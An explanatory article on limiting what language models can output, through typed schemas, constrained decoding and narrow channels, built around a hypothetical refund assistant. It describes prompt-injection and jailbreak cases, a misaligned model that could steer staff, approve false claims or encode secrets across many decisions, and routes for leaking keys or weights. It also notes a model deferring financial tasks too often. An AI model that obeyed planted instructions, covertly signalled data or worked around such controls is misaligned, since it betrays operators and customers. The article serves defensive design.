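# Restricting what AI models can output as a safety control: typed schemas, constrained decoding and narrow channels

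## What is being restricted, and against whom

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, normally replies in prose. Developers can instead require it to answer yes or no, give a number between 1 and 10, pick from a list, or fill in a form whose fields accept only certain kinds of value. Much of the appeal is convenience, because ordinary software handles a yes or a number far more easily than a paragraph. But these limits can also improve safety. A model that can output only one of three words cannot write malware, leak a home address or manipulate an employee. How much protection this gives depends on whether the threat comes from the person using the model, an outsider whose text the model reads, or the model itself.

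### From tokens to actions

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The reply ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

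Next-token prediction does not separate instructions from information. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". A company's instructions, a customer's complaint and a line the customer pasted from a website all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect what it generates next.

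An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are software functions that do things like send an email, query a database or pay out money. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the usual loop. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. To use a tool, the model emits a tool call, a structured piece of text that contains an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the inputs, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*. The developer's program reads the call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, sometimes making more calls, until it gives a final answer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the code instead. In both cases, *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Every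 action first passes through ordinary software, which can reject a call that lacks a permitted form.

### The refund assistant

Suppose an online shop uses a model to sort refund requests. The model receives the shop's refund policy, the order record and the customer's message, and it may only answer "approve", "reject" or "escalate". On "approve", the shop's program refunds the price in the order record to the card used for the purchase. On "reject", it sends a standard letter, and on "escalate", it puts the case in an employee's queue. The model never supplies an amount, a card number or any text for the customer.

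The shop sets this limit with a schema, a written description of the fields an output must have and the type of value allowed in each. In JSON, a common format for passing data between programs, it might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "decision": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["approve", "reject", "escalate"] }
  },
  "required": ["decision"],
  "additionalProperties": false
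}
```

The only field, `decision`, is an enum, so its value must come from a fixed list of choices. The second-to-last line makes the field required, and the last line forbids any other fields. The last line matters as much for safety as the enum, because an extra field could hold anything.

Free text, which allows any string, is the opposite of an enum, but a schema can include it and often does. OpenAI's guide *Structured Outputs* gives an example in which a model builds a web page from parts. Each part's type is an enum with six values, including button and form, while its label is a plain string. The result always fits the schema, but the label can contain any words. The refund assistant would have the same weakness if the shop added a free-text `reason` field so that employees could see why the model made its decision. Requiring valid JSON therefore restricts little unless the schema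 also limits the values each field can take.

A schema can restrict either the model's reply or the inputs of a tool call. OpenAI recommends the tool-call option when the model connects to a company's own systems. The shop could use either, as long as the software serving the model enforces the schema, which it can do by blocking tokens that would break the format.

### Three adversaries

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), sorts the risks of AI by structural features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. Two of its four risk areas have an adversary, which is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The other two are mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing it, and structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems. A refund assistant that misreads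 a delivery date has made a mistake, and the main remedy is testing. Computer security adds a third adversary, the outsider who writes text that the model will read.

**The user.** Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, for instance by asking for help with a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers train models to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is a request designed to get the model to help anyway.

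Suppose a customer disguises a request for a fraudulent email as a complaint and enters it in the refund form. With a free-text chatbot, preventing the email depends largely on whether the model refuses. The refund assistant can return only one of three decisions, so the customer doesn't get the email even if the jailbreak works completely.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a furniture retailer's chatbot that answers questions and files returns. One risk is a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the bot to say something off-topic or disparaging about the company. A separate classifier could screen out off-topic questions, but it makes a single decision for the whole message, so an attacker may get an improper question through by combining it with a proper one. Limiting the bot to three fixed answers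 does not depend on judging the topic correctly. However, the bot then can't tell a customer the opening hours, and the limit doesn't stop a customer from lying about a broken lamp.

**Untrusted sources of text.** Prompt injection means planting instructions in material a model reads, to divert the model from its user's task. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from jailbreaking by the number of parties involved. A jailbreak involves two parties, a trusted model provider and an untrusted user. Prompt injection involves three, a trusted provider, a trusted application developer and an untrusted source of data. The planted instruction may look harmless. In one of the paper's examples, a job applicant adds a line to a CV telling the model to print 10, the top score. That line contains nothing a filter for harmful content would detect.

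Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" for attacks by both users and third parties. The narrower sense is more useful here because an output restriction works differently against the two. In the refund example, the task belongs to the shop, and the customer's message is data. The same customer could misuse the model by asking it for a fraudulent email, or attempt prompt injection by including a line meant to override the refund policy.

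The line may also come from someone else. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who tricks a customer into entering a malicious prompt. The chatbot then looks up the customer's data and puts it in a web address, which leaks the data when the customer clicks on it or the chat window loads it as an image. An assistant limited to three words cannot produce a web address, and it cannot refund a different order, since it never names one.

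A model limited to permitted answers can still give one of them for a bad reason. Chen and colleagues describe an email program that asks a model whether a message is trying to sell something, yes or no. The message contains an order to output "no", an answer that fits the format. In the shop example, the equivalent is a message that gets the model to approve a refund, which would cost the shop that one refund.

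That is a much smaller loss than a leaked customer database, but the shop's setup still fails the standard that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set for their designs. They hold that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any consequential action. Paying out money is such an action, so to meet the standard, the shop would have to take the payment decision away from the model. For example, an employee could confirm each approval against the order record without relying on the model's answer. A cap on refunds, written in ordinary code, would only limit the damage.

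**The model.** Shah and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to cover a bias that the model picked up in training. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human checking, although it knows they are wrong. They propose that developers first try to train a model that does not pursue harmful aims, then add a second line of defence meant to limit the harm if training fails. This second line treats the model as computer security treats an untrusted insider, and it includes restricted output.

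A misaligned refund assistant with free text could write persuasive case notes to steer the shop's employees, leave instructions for other models that read those notes, or copy customer records into a letter. Restricting it to a three-way answer prevents all of this, provided that answer is its only output. If the model also writes out its reasoning and people or programs act on it, the same risks return.

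The model still makes the decisions. The same output limits apply whether the attacker is the model itself or a dishonest customer, but the customer controls only one message, while the model decides every case. It could approve claims it knows to be false, or vary its choices over thousands of cases in a pattern that another system could read.

### Structured inputs and schemas that users write

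Restricting a model's output is different from structuring its input, though the two are easy to confuse. StruQ, a method by Chen and colleagues, puts the developer's instructions and outside data into separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the first part. The idea comes from databases, where a program can send a command and its data separately so that the data can never run as a command.

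David C thinks the comparison with databases is dangerous. A database engine treats commands and data differently, but a language model has no such division inside it, and training can only add one on top. He wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which apply fixed rules outside the model to constrain what the system can do. The refund schema is one such safeguard when software enforces it. StruQ is meant to make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction, and the schema limits what can happen if the model does follow it, so a shop could sensibly use both.

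It also matters who writes the schema. In OpenAI's service, whoever makes a request supplies the schema with it. For the refund assistant, that is the operator, the company that built the model into its product. Customers supply only a message, so they cannot add a fourth answer to the list. A programmer with direct access to the model is both the user and the author of the schema, and can include any number of free-text fields and choose the wording of every option in an enum. The schema therefore does not prevent that programmer from misusing the model. It may even work against the model's safety training because, as OpenAI notes, a refusal may not match the schema.

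### Measuring attacks and usefulness

Researchers judge these defences by two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal in a test. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks the system completes.

Suppose the shop tests the assistant on 200 honest requests that employees have already decided. The assistant gets 180 right, so its utility is 90%. The shop then plants instructions in 50 messages that its policy would reject, and the assistant approves 4, so the attack success rate is 8%. To measure the effect of the planted instructions, the shop would also have to run the same 50 messages without them. If the assistant still wrongly approves 3, the problem is mostly its judgement of refunds.

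The rate also depends on which goal the tester picks. The schema guarantees a rate of zero if the goal is to make the assistant output a customer's address, but gives no guarantee if the goal is to get a particular claim approved.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test for prompt injection. It gives agents ordinary tasks in simulated workplaces with email, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. Each security test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, which the testers plant in material the agent will come across, such as an email in the inbox. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 pairs. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairs at over 900.

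AgentDojo reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the fraction of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task and the attack has no side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the fraction of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

When the testers try several attacks on the same pair, they can count the pair as lost if any of them works, which approximates an attacker who picks the best method for each case. They judge the outcome using fixed checks on the state of the simulated workplace, such as whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because a planted instruction good enough to divert the agent might divert the judge too. The score still depends on the details of the check. *Render Before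 Reading* (2026) uses a strict one, counting an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal with the required arguments, such as the right account number.

The attack success rate and the rate of completing legitimate tasks each mean little without the other. A refund assistant that escalates every message has an attack success rate of zero for wrongful approvals, but it also handles no legitimate refunds itself. Real agents can also tend to defer too much. *Render Before Reading* gave one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, an extra instruction saying that it had enough information to act, because under the default instructions it often put off financial tasks that left some detail open.

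## How a model is held to a format

The shop can get "approve", "reject" or "escalate" out of its refund assistant in three ways. It can ask for one of these words in the prompt. It can check each answer and have the model try again if it is invalid. Or it can use constrained decoding, which at each step of generation blocks every token that could not lead to a valid output.

### Asking and checking

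A good model will nearly always answer with one of three words when the prompt asks it to, but models can fail most of the time on harder formats. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 scripts fit the researchers' grammar, the rules that define which strings count as valid output.

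The bigger problem for safety is that an attacker's planted instruction may override the request for a format, and a misaligned model can ignore that request.

Checking afterwards doesn't rely on the model's cooperation. An ordinary program compares each answer with the schema and discards it if it doesn't fit, so nothing invalid reaches the code that pays refunds. This limits what gets through as strictly as constrained decoding does, as long as no person or other program reads the discarded answers. If the shop copies them into an error log that employees read, the assistant can send those employees free text through the log.

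The drawback is that the number of attempts is unpredictable. At the SQLite success rate of 0.4%, the model would need 250 attempts on average to produce one valid script. The shop would have to set a maximum and send the case to an employee once the model reaches it, which could also let an attacker flood the employees' queue.

### Masking, step by step

Constrained decoding produces a valid output in one attempt. Before the model starts, an engine (the software that enforces the format) turns the schema into a grammar and compiles the grammar into an automaton or a parser. Either one reads text from left to right and tracks what may come next. A finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it reads characters, is enough for a list of words. JSON objects can contain other objects to any depth, so the engine must also track which ones are still open. A pushdown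 automaton does this with a stack, adding an entry when a new part of the grammar begins and removing it when that part ends.

The software then repeats these steps for every token:

1. The model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine finds the allowed tokens, meaning those after which the text could still become a valid output.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero. The list of allowed and blocked tokens is the mask.
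4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
5. It samples a token from the new probabilities, and the automaton moves to its next state.

The end marker is also a token, and the engine allows it only when the output is complete.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give the formula for the masked distribution. If *s* is the text so far, *p* the model's probability and *q* the probability after masking, then for each token *t*:

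```
q(t | s) = p(t | s) / Z(s)    if t is allowed after s
q(t | s) = 0                  otherwise

Z(s) = the sum of p(t | s) over all allowed tokens
```

Suppose the refund assistant has already produced `{"decision":"` and each of the three answers is a single token. The customer's message contains a planted instruction to write a letter of apology, and it has worked, so the model's most likely next token is "Dear".

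| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.12 | yes | 0.60 |
| reject | 0.06 | yes | 0.30 |
| escalate | 0.02 | yes | 0.10 |
| Dear | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| all others together | 0.30 | no | 0 |

Here *Z* is 0.12 + 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.20, and dividing each allowed probability by 0.20 gives the last column. After masking, "approve" is still twice as likely as "reject", and the letter has zero probability.

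The shop's program receives an ordinary "approve", with no warning that 80% of the model's probability was on tokens outside the list. A shop that ran its own model could record *Z* and send cases with a low value to an employee.

### Tokens that cross boundaries

In practice an answer may span several tokens. A vocabulary typically has 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, according to the developers of LLGuidance, an engine from Microsoft Research, and it includes a token for each possible byte. The model could therefore write "approve" whole, in two pieces or letter by letter, and after each piece the engine has to recognise the text so far as the start of a valid answer.

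A token can also span more than one part of the grammar. The LLGuidance developers give the example of a short JSON object with a question and an answer, where the token `","` closes the question's text, adds a comma and opens the name of the next field. After "approve" in the refund schema, the engine must block this token because there is no second field, but it must allow `"}`, which closes both the string and the object. If the schema had a `reason` field after the decision, `","` would be valid.

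An engine that checked only the first character of a token that crosses a boundary would let invalid text through. Blocking every such token would keep invalid text out, but it would push the model into unusual ways of splitting text. Models learn almost entirely from text split in one standard way, so this could make their answers worse. Some tokens contain only part of a character, such as a fragment of an emoji, so the engine in *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) works on bytes instead of characters.

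### Keeping the overhead low

Running the full grammar on every token in the vocabulary at each step would be slow, since Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 of them. But the engine can work at the same time as the model, because it runs on a CPU while the model runs on a GPU. If the engine finishes the mask before the model finishes its own computation, enforcing the format takes no extra time. The LLGuidance developers estimate that the engine has 0.1 to 10 milliseconds per output token, depending on the model's speed, the number of CPU cores and how many requests the server handles at once.

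Outlines, an early engine by Brandon Willard and Rémi Louf, compiles the format into a finite automaton and stores results for the most common pieces of the grammar. XGrammar uses a pushdown automaton and checks most tokens in advance. Dong and colleagues noticed that the current position in the grammar determines whether most tokens are valid, whatever the rest of the stack contains. For Llama 3.1 and JSON, only 1,134 of the 128,000 tokens needed the full stack, mainly tokens that cross a boundary between parts of the grammar. Working out in advance what can follow each part reduced that number to 120.

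LLGuidance computes its masks during generation. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If no valid output can continue with the letter "x", the engine skips every token that starts with "x". It also handles words and punctuation with fast pattern matching and calls the slower parser for only 0.1–1% of tokens. The developers report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask in the documentation for version 1.7.5.

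Agents make the problem harder because each request may come with a different set of tools, and so a different grammar. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of grammars it has already compiled, which cut preparation time from more than 1,000 milliseconds with XGrammar to about 10. In a test of tool calls, generation took at most 6% longer than with no format enforced.

Each team's tests show its own tool to be faster. Li and colleagues measured LLGuidance at about 250 microseconds per token on one format and over 1,000 on another, far more than its developers report. But by either team's figures, speed is rarely a good reason not to enforce a format.

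XGrammar-2 also lets a model switch between free text and tool calls. The model writes without restriction until it produces a tag that opens a tool call, and the engine then enforces that tool's schema until the call ends. This suits a chatbot that looks up orders between sentences, but a developer who wants a narrow output has to leave the free-text mode out of the grammar.

### How masking shifts the probabilities

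The mask rules out tokens that cannot lead to a valid output, but it does not account for how likely the model is to reach a valid output from each remaining token. Masking can therefore change which valid answer the model produces.

Suppose the refund model splits "approve" into "app" and "rove", and "escalate" into "esc" and "alate". In one case it gives "app" a probability of 0.9 and "esc" 0.1, but it would most likely complete "app" as "appeal", which isn't on the list. Without the constraint, it would finish with a valid answer only 1% of the time after "app", but 90% after "esc".

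Without a mask, the model would produce a valid "approve" with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid "escalate" with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Among its valid answers, "approve" would make up 0.009 / 0.099, or about 9%. With the mask, both first tokens are allowed, so the model still starts with "app" 90% of the time, and the engine then blocks everything except "rove". As a result, the shop approves 90% of such refunds, even though the model is ten times as likely to produce a valid "escalate" as a valid "approve" without the mask.

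Checking and retrying would have given the right 9%, since it throws away whole answers and leaves the proportions among the valid ones unchanged. Kanghee Park and colleagues described the problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). As Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues explain, their correction multiplies each token's probability by its "expected future grammaticality", the chance that the model, left alone, would go on to finish with a valid output:

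```
correct probability of t = p(t | s) × c(s, t) / (the sum of p × c over all allowed tokens)

c(s, t) = the chance of a valid ending after s followed by t
```

For "app" this gives 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099, the same 9%. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proved that plain masking gives the correct probabilities at a step only if *c* is the same for every allowed token. That condition roughly holds when the model already produces valid answers almost every time, because *c* is then close to 1 for every allowed token. So the format is still worth describing in the prompt when an engine enforces it. Anthropic automatically adds an explanation of the format to the instructions whenever a developer uses structured outputs.

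The distortion can be large even when a format allows few outputs. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on JSON formats with between 3 and 24 valid outputs. They measured total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance between the masked and the correct distribution ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. It reached 0.996 for strings of correctly nested brackets, which the model almost never produced without masking.

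Computing *c* exactly is impractical for complicated grammars. Nie and colleagues proved that it is #P-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. But for a short list of possible outputs, software can add up the model's probability for each whole answer. In their JSON tests, this removed the distortion almost completely on formats with up to 2,000 valid outputs. The tightest restrictions, which are the most useful for safety, are therefore also the easiest to correct. The shop could score all three answers in full, or choose words that each begin with a token the model would use for nothing else.

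Larger grammars need an approximation. Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which generates many outputs, records the invalid ones and makes the model less likely to repeat the steps that led to them. ASAp eventually approaches the correct distribution. But *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that it has to produce each kind of error before it can avoid it, and a long output can go wrong in very many ways. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that after 100 samples ASAp was still further from the correct distribution than plain masking.

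Their own method starts from a masked output, cuts it off at some point and has the model write a new ending under the mask. It then chooses between the old and new versions by comparing the probability the model assigns to each, correcting for how likely masked generation was to produce it. Every version is valid, and more rounds bring the results closer to the correct distribution.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small statistical model to estimate *c* from the state of the parser and the next token. Training requires 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar and takes at most five minutes. On 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers, the average gap from the correct distribution under their two main versions was between a fifth and a quarter of the gap under plain masking, and they took at most 1.25 times as long. Results on database queries were less even, and plain masking was still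 the best method on one of the four. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model itself, keeping the mask on and rewarding complete outputs so that the model can learn which first steps lead to good valid endings.

All of this changes how often the assistant chooses each valid answer, but not whether its output is valid. The shop should test the assistant with the mask on, because an assistant that made good decisions in free text could make different ones once the engine restricts it.

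### What masking guarantees

Constrained decoding guarantees that any output that finishes normally fits the grammar. A valid output is possible before the first token, the engine allows only tokens that keep one possible, and it allows the end marker only when the text is complete. The guarantee does not depend on the probabilities the model assigns, so it holds even if a jailbreak or prompt injection succeeds or the model has its own aims.

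It is only as useful as the grammar, however, because free text anywhere in the grammar still lets almost anything through.

The guarantee also covers only outputs that finish. Developers set a maximum length, and a model that reaches it leaves an incomplete object. This is unlikely with a short enum, but a free-text field can go on indefinitely. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in 2024, Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that with enforced formats "failures are rarer but more catastrophic". A model can get stuck producing valid text without ever closing the object, and the developer waits and pays until the model reaches the limit. The shop's program should discard incomplete output instead of repairing it, because a repair is a guess at what the model would have written.

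The procedure doesn't check whether an answer is true or sensible. A grammar can require a date in the right form but can't verify that the parcel arrived that day. Enforcement may even encourage a model to invent answers. OpenAI warns that a model may make up values if the input has nothing to do with the schema, and suggests telling the model what to return in such cases. The refund schema includes "escalate" for this purpose. A schema with only "approve" and "reject" would force the model to make a refund decision even on a message about opening hours.

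Finally, the engine has to enforce the whole schema and work with the rest of the software. When Li and colleagues ran LLGuidance inside SGLang, a program for serving models, one small model returned empty outputs and another drifted from English into other languages. An ordinary check after generation would catch the empty outputs, so it is worth keeping even when an engine enforces the format.

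### Strict modes in late 2026

Most developers use engines through a provider's service. OpenAI introduced its strict mode in August 2024, and *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that outputs matched the schema 100% of the time in OpenAI's own test. LLGuidance's developers say that OpenAI's service was using their engine by May 2025. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) records a public test version in November 2025 and a general release in February 2026.

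OpenAI and Anthropic both support only part of JSON Schema, the standard language for schemas. The table shows OpenAI's rules as of August 2026 and Anthropic's as of December 2026.

| Schema feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Enum | Up to 1,000 values in a schema | Yes, but capital letters may differ |
| Lowest and highest number | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | No |
| Pattern that text must match | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Simple patterns only |
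| Length of a list | Yes, except on fine-tuned models | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Optional fields | No, but a field can accept an empty value | Up to 24 per request |
| Objects that contain objects of the same kind | Yes | No |
| Fields the schema doesn't name | Always forbidden | Always forbidden |

Limits on numbers matter most for safety. Suppose the shop adds an `amount` field with a maximum of 50. OpenAI's engine can enforce the maximum unless the shop uses a fine-tuned model, which is one trained further on the shop's own examples. Anthropic's service rejects a schema that contains a maximum, but most of the company's programming libraries move the limit into the field's description before sending the schema, and the model may ignore it there. Only some library functions then check the answer against the original schema. With the others, the shop could receive an answer that fits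 the schema that was sent but has an amount of 5,000. The safe course is to check the amount again in the code that makes the payment.

Anthropic also makes a smaller exception for enums. The model may return a listed value with different capitalization, most often in the first letter of a word after a space, and the service reports no error. A program that looks for "approve" and treats every other answer as a rejection would reject a customer when the model returned "Approve". Anthropic advises developers to ignore capitalization when comparing values and to avoid options that differ only in capitalization. The shop should also send any answer it doesn't recognise to an employee.

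OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can both return a refusal instead of a valid answer. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field. Anthropic marks the response as a refusal, but the request still counts as successful and the text may not fit the schema. The shop's program has to check for a refusal before it reads the decision.

Developers turn on strict mode for tool calls one tool at a time. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes the same kind of token blocking for the inputs of strict tools. Anthropic allows at most 20 of these per request and suggests reserving the setting for tools where a violation would cause real problems. For the others, it relies on the model to follow the schema. In OpenAI's service, a tool call without strict mode is valid JSON but may not match the tool's schema. A developer who has decided which of an agent's 50 tools can do harm could therefore require strict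 inputs for sending email and paying money, and allow looser ones for searching a catalogue.

Complicated schemas also take time to prepare. Anthropic stops compiling a grammar after 180 seconds. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says compiling a new grammar can take about 90 seconds on Amazon Bedrock, its service offering models from several companies. Anthropic and Bedrock both keep the compiled grammar for 24 hours. Anthropic does this even for customers whose prompts and answers it doesn't store, and it tells developers to keep patients' health information out of field names and enum values. A clinic that listed its patients' names and diagnoses as the permitted answers would put them in the less protected part of the request.

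## How much a restricted output can carry

Masking or checking ensures that the refund assistant returns only one of three words, but whoever controls the model can still convey information by choosing which word it returns. An output channel's capacity is the largest number of bits it can carry, per message or over a period, whatever encoding an attacker uses. Capacity measures how narrow a restriction is.

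### Counting the possible answers

One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish four possibilities, three can distinguish eight, and *b* answers can distinguish 2^*b*. Picking out one of *K* possible values therefore takes log2 *K* bits, and a message with *K* possible values carries at most that much. A series of *n* such messages can take *K*^*n* different forms, so the bits add up:

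```
capacity of one message = log2 K
capacity of n messages  = n × log2 K
```

| Output | Possible values | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Approve, reject or escalate | 3 | 1.58 |
| Whole number from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Enum with 1,000 choices | 1,000 | 10 |
| 32-bit integer | about 4.3 billion | 32 |
| 200 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 100,000^200 | about 3,300 |

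These figures are ceilings. If the assistant approves 60% of requests, rejects 30% and escalates 10%, each decision carries only 1.30 bits on average, because the decisions are partly predictable. Ordinary prose also falls far below its ceiling, because earlier words make later ones easier to guess. The ceiling is the right figure for safety, because an attacker who controls the model can make it use all three decisions equally often or write gibberish.

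The count must include every outcome the receiver can tell apart, even those missing from the schema. A provider's service can also return a refusal or an incomplete answer, which gives the refund assistant five outcomes and a capacity of 2.3 bits. If the shop's program treats both extra outcomes as "escalate", someone who sees only the program's decision can distinguish three outcomes.

### Types, lists and repeated calls

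A field with a strict type can still carry a lot of information. A 32-bit integer can identify any customer of any shop, or hold four characters of text. A list of 100 such integers carries 3,200 bits, about as much as 200 tokens of free text. JSON doesn't limit how many digits a number can have, so an integer field without a maximum can carry as much as the output's length limit allows. Some defences therefore rank types by capacity to determine which values a model with access to tools may see.

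Lists need a maximum length as well as a type for their items. A list of up to ten refund decisions has 88,573 possible values and carries 16.4 bits, while a list with no maximum length has no fixed limit on how much it can carry. Optional fields also add capacity, because leaving a field out is one more possible value. An optional three-way enum has four states, which is 2 bits. Spacing and capitalization can also carry information unless software rewrites every answer in one standard form.

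The timing of an output also carries information. Suppose a customer can tell apart eight delays before a refund decision arrives. Each decision then has 24 distinguishable outcomes and carries 4.6 bits, nearly three times as much as the word alone. The shop could close this channel by releasing every decision a fixed time after the request, long enough to cover the slowest case, but most customers would then wait longer than necessary.

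Repeated use usually adds the most capacity. Over 10,000 cases, the three-way decision can carry 15,850 bits, or about 2,000 characters of plain text. That is enough for a page of instructions or a few dozen customers' addresses. To work out how much a system could leak, a developer therefore has to add up the capacity of every output channel over the whole period that matters.

### Information and harm

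Capacity measures how many different messages are possible, not what effect any of them would have. A long poem may carry thousands of bits and harm nobody, while one bit can be enough to release a payment or open a door.

A few bits can also help a lot when the receiver already knows most of the answer. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested this in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) with two Anthropic models, the smaller Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus. Haiku attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus answered them, and Haiku then revised its work. This fixed 23–72% of the problems Haiku had got wrong alone on the easier test sets and 7–38% on the harder ones. Opus sent 10 bits per problem, whereas its full answer to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, typically takes about 18,000.

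Some of that improvement came from Haiku checking its own work, since it did nearly as well on several of the easier sets when it answered its own questions. Opus's answers mattered more on the harder sets. The method fails when the small model lacks a specific fact, such as the square root of 17 to six decimal places, because it can't easily find the digits with a few yes-or-no questions.

The same would be true of a person seeking harmful help. Someone with a nearly complete plan could use a yes-or-no channel to find the mistake in it, while a novice would gain much less from the same number of bits.

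### Learning a secret from a few answers

Low capacity gives a firm guarantee when an attacker has to learn something long. Yao (2026), in *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?*, proved the relevant bound for services that judge whether an image came from a camera or an AI system, but the argument applies to any secret. Suppose an attacker sees *q* answers, each with at most *M* possible values, and then acts on what they reveal. Let ρ be the chance that the best blind guess succeeds, meaning the best action the attacker could take without seeing any answers. Then:

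```
chance of success ≤ M^q × ρ
```

The proof counts the possible sequences of answers. There are at most *M*^*q* of them, and the attacker takes one final action after each. Any single action works for at most a fraction ρ of the possible secrets, so all of these actions together work for at most a fraction *M*^*q* · ρ. The bound holds even if the attacker chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the number of possible sequences stays the same.

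Suppose the shop includes a secret key in the instructions it gives the refund assistant. The key is 128 random bits, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1 in 2^128. An attacker submits refund requests containing instructions that make the model signal the key through its decisions. After 40 decisions, the attacker's chance of knowing the key is at most 3^40 / 2^128, or about 4 in 100 billion billion. After 80 decisions the bound is 43%, and from 81 onwards it exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the attacker's chance of success.

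The protection therefore depends on limiting the number of answers as well as on the enum. The shop would have to count decisions across all its customers, since one attacker can open many accounts, and change the key well before the total reached 80. A shorter secret can leak much sooner, since nine three-way answers are enough to convey a four-digit PIN. Keeping the key out of the model's input would avoid the problem altogether.

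The bound can also mislead if ρ covers only a single guess. Suppose the attacker has a file encrypted with the key and enough computing power to try 2^60 keys on it. The best blind attempt then succeeds with probability 2^60 / 2^128, and 40 decisions raise the limit on the attacker's chance of success to about 4%. The decisions only need to convey enough of the key to make the remaining search manageable.

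The bound on how much information the output can carry doesn't protect against a wrongful refund, because the attacker needs only one "approve" and doesn't have to learn anything from it. Cutting the schema from three answers to two would reduce its capacity from 1.58 bits to 1, but a wrongful approval would be just as easy to get.

Allowing fewer possible answers could even make a system easier to attack. Yao points out that letting a system abstain adds a possible answer but can make attacks less successful, because the system accepts fewer inputs. In the refund schema, "escalate" has the same effect if the assistant uses it for suspicious claims that it would otherwise approve.

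Most answers tell an attacker less about what they want to know than the answer's capacity would allow, but extra data returned with an answer can reveal much more. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) attacked seven models to try to extract hidden instructions, get harmful answers and recover text that the models had been trained to forget. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, needed about 100, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. When an attack adapted to earlier replies, doubling the information in each reply roughly halved the number of queries needed.

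According to Kaneko and Baldwin, an attacker needs at least log2(1/ε) / *I* queries, where ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept and *I* is the number of bits each reply reveals about the target. This minimum is guaranteed only when the target has many possible values, like a hidden prompt. If the target is a yes-or-no fact and a reply reveals it outright, one query is enough, although the formula gives about seven for a 1% chance of failure.

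The models in these tests wrote free text, so the query counts don't apply to a three-word answer, but the effect of extra data probably does. If the shop returned the probability of each decision along with the decision, a fraudster could see whether a small change to a rejected claim had brought it closer to approval.

### Limits on outbound data

Limiting how much data can leave a developer's servers can be enough to prevent the theft of a model's weights. These are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The thief might be an outsider who has broken into the servers or a misaligned model trying to copy itself elsewhere. In the Redwood Research post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that weights are far larger than most secrets, such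 as emails or source code. A cap could therefore stop a thief from taking the weights even if it was too high to stop the theft of an email.

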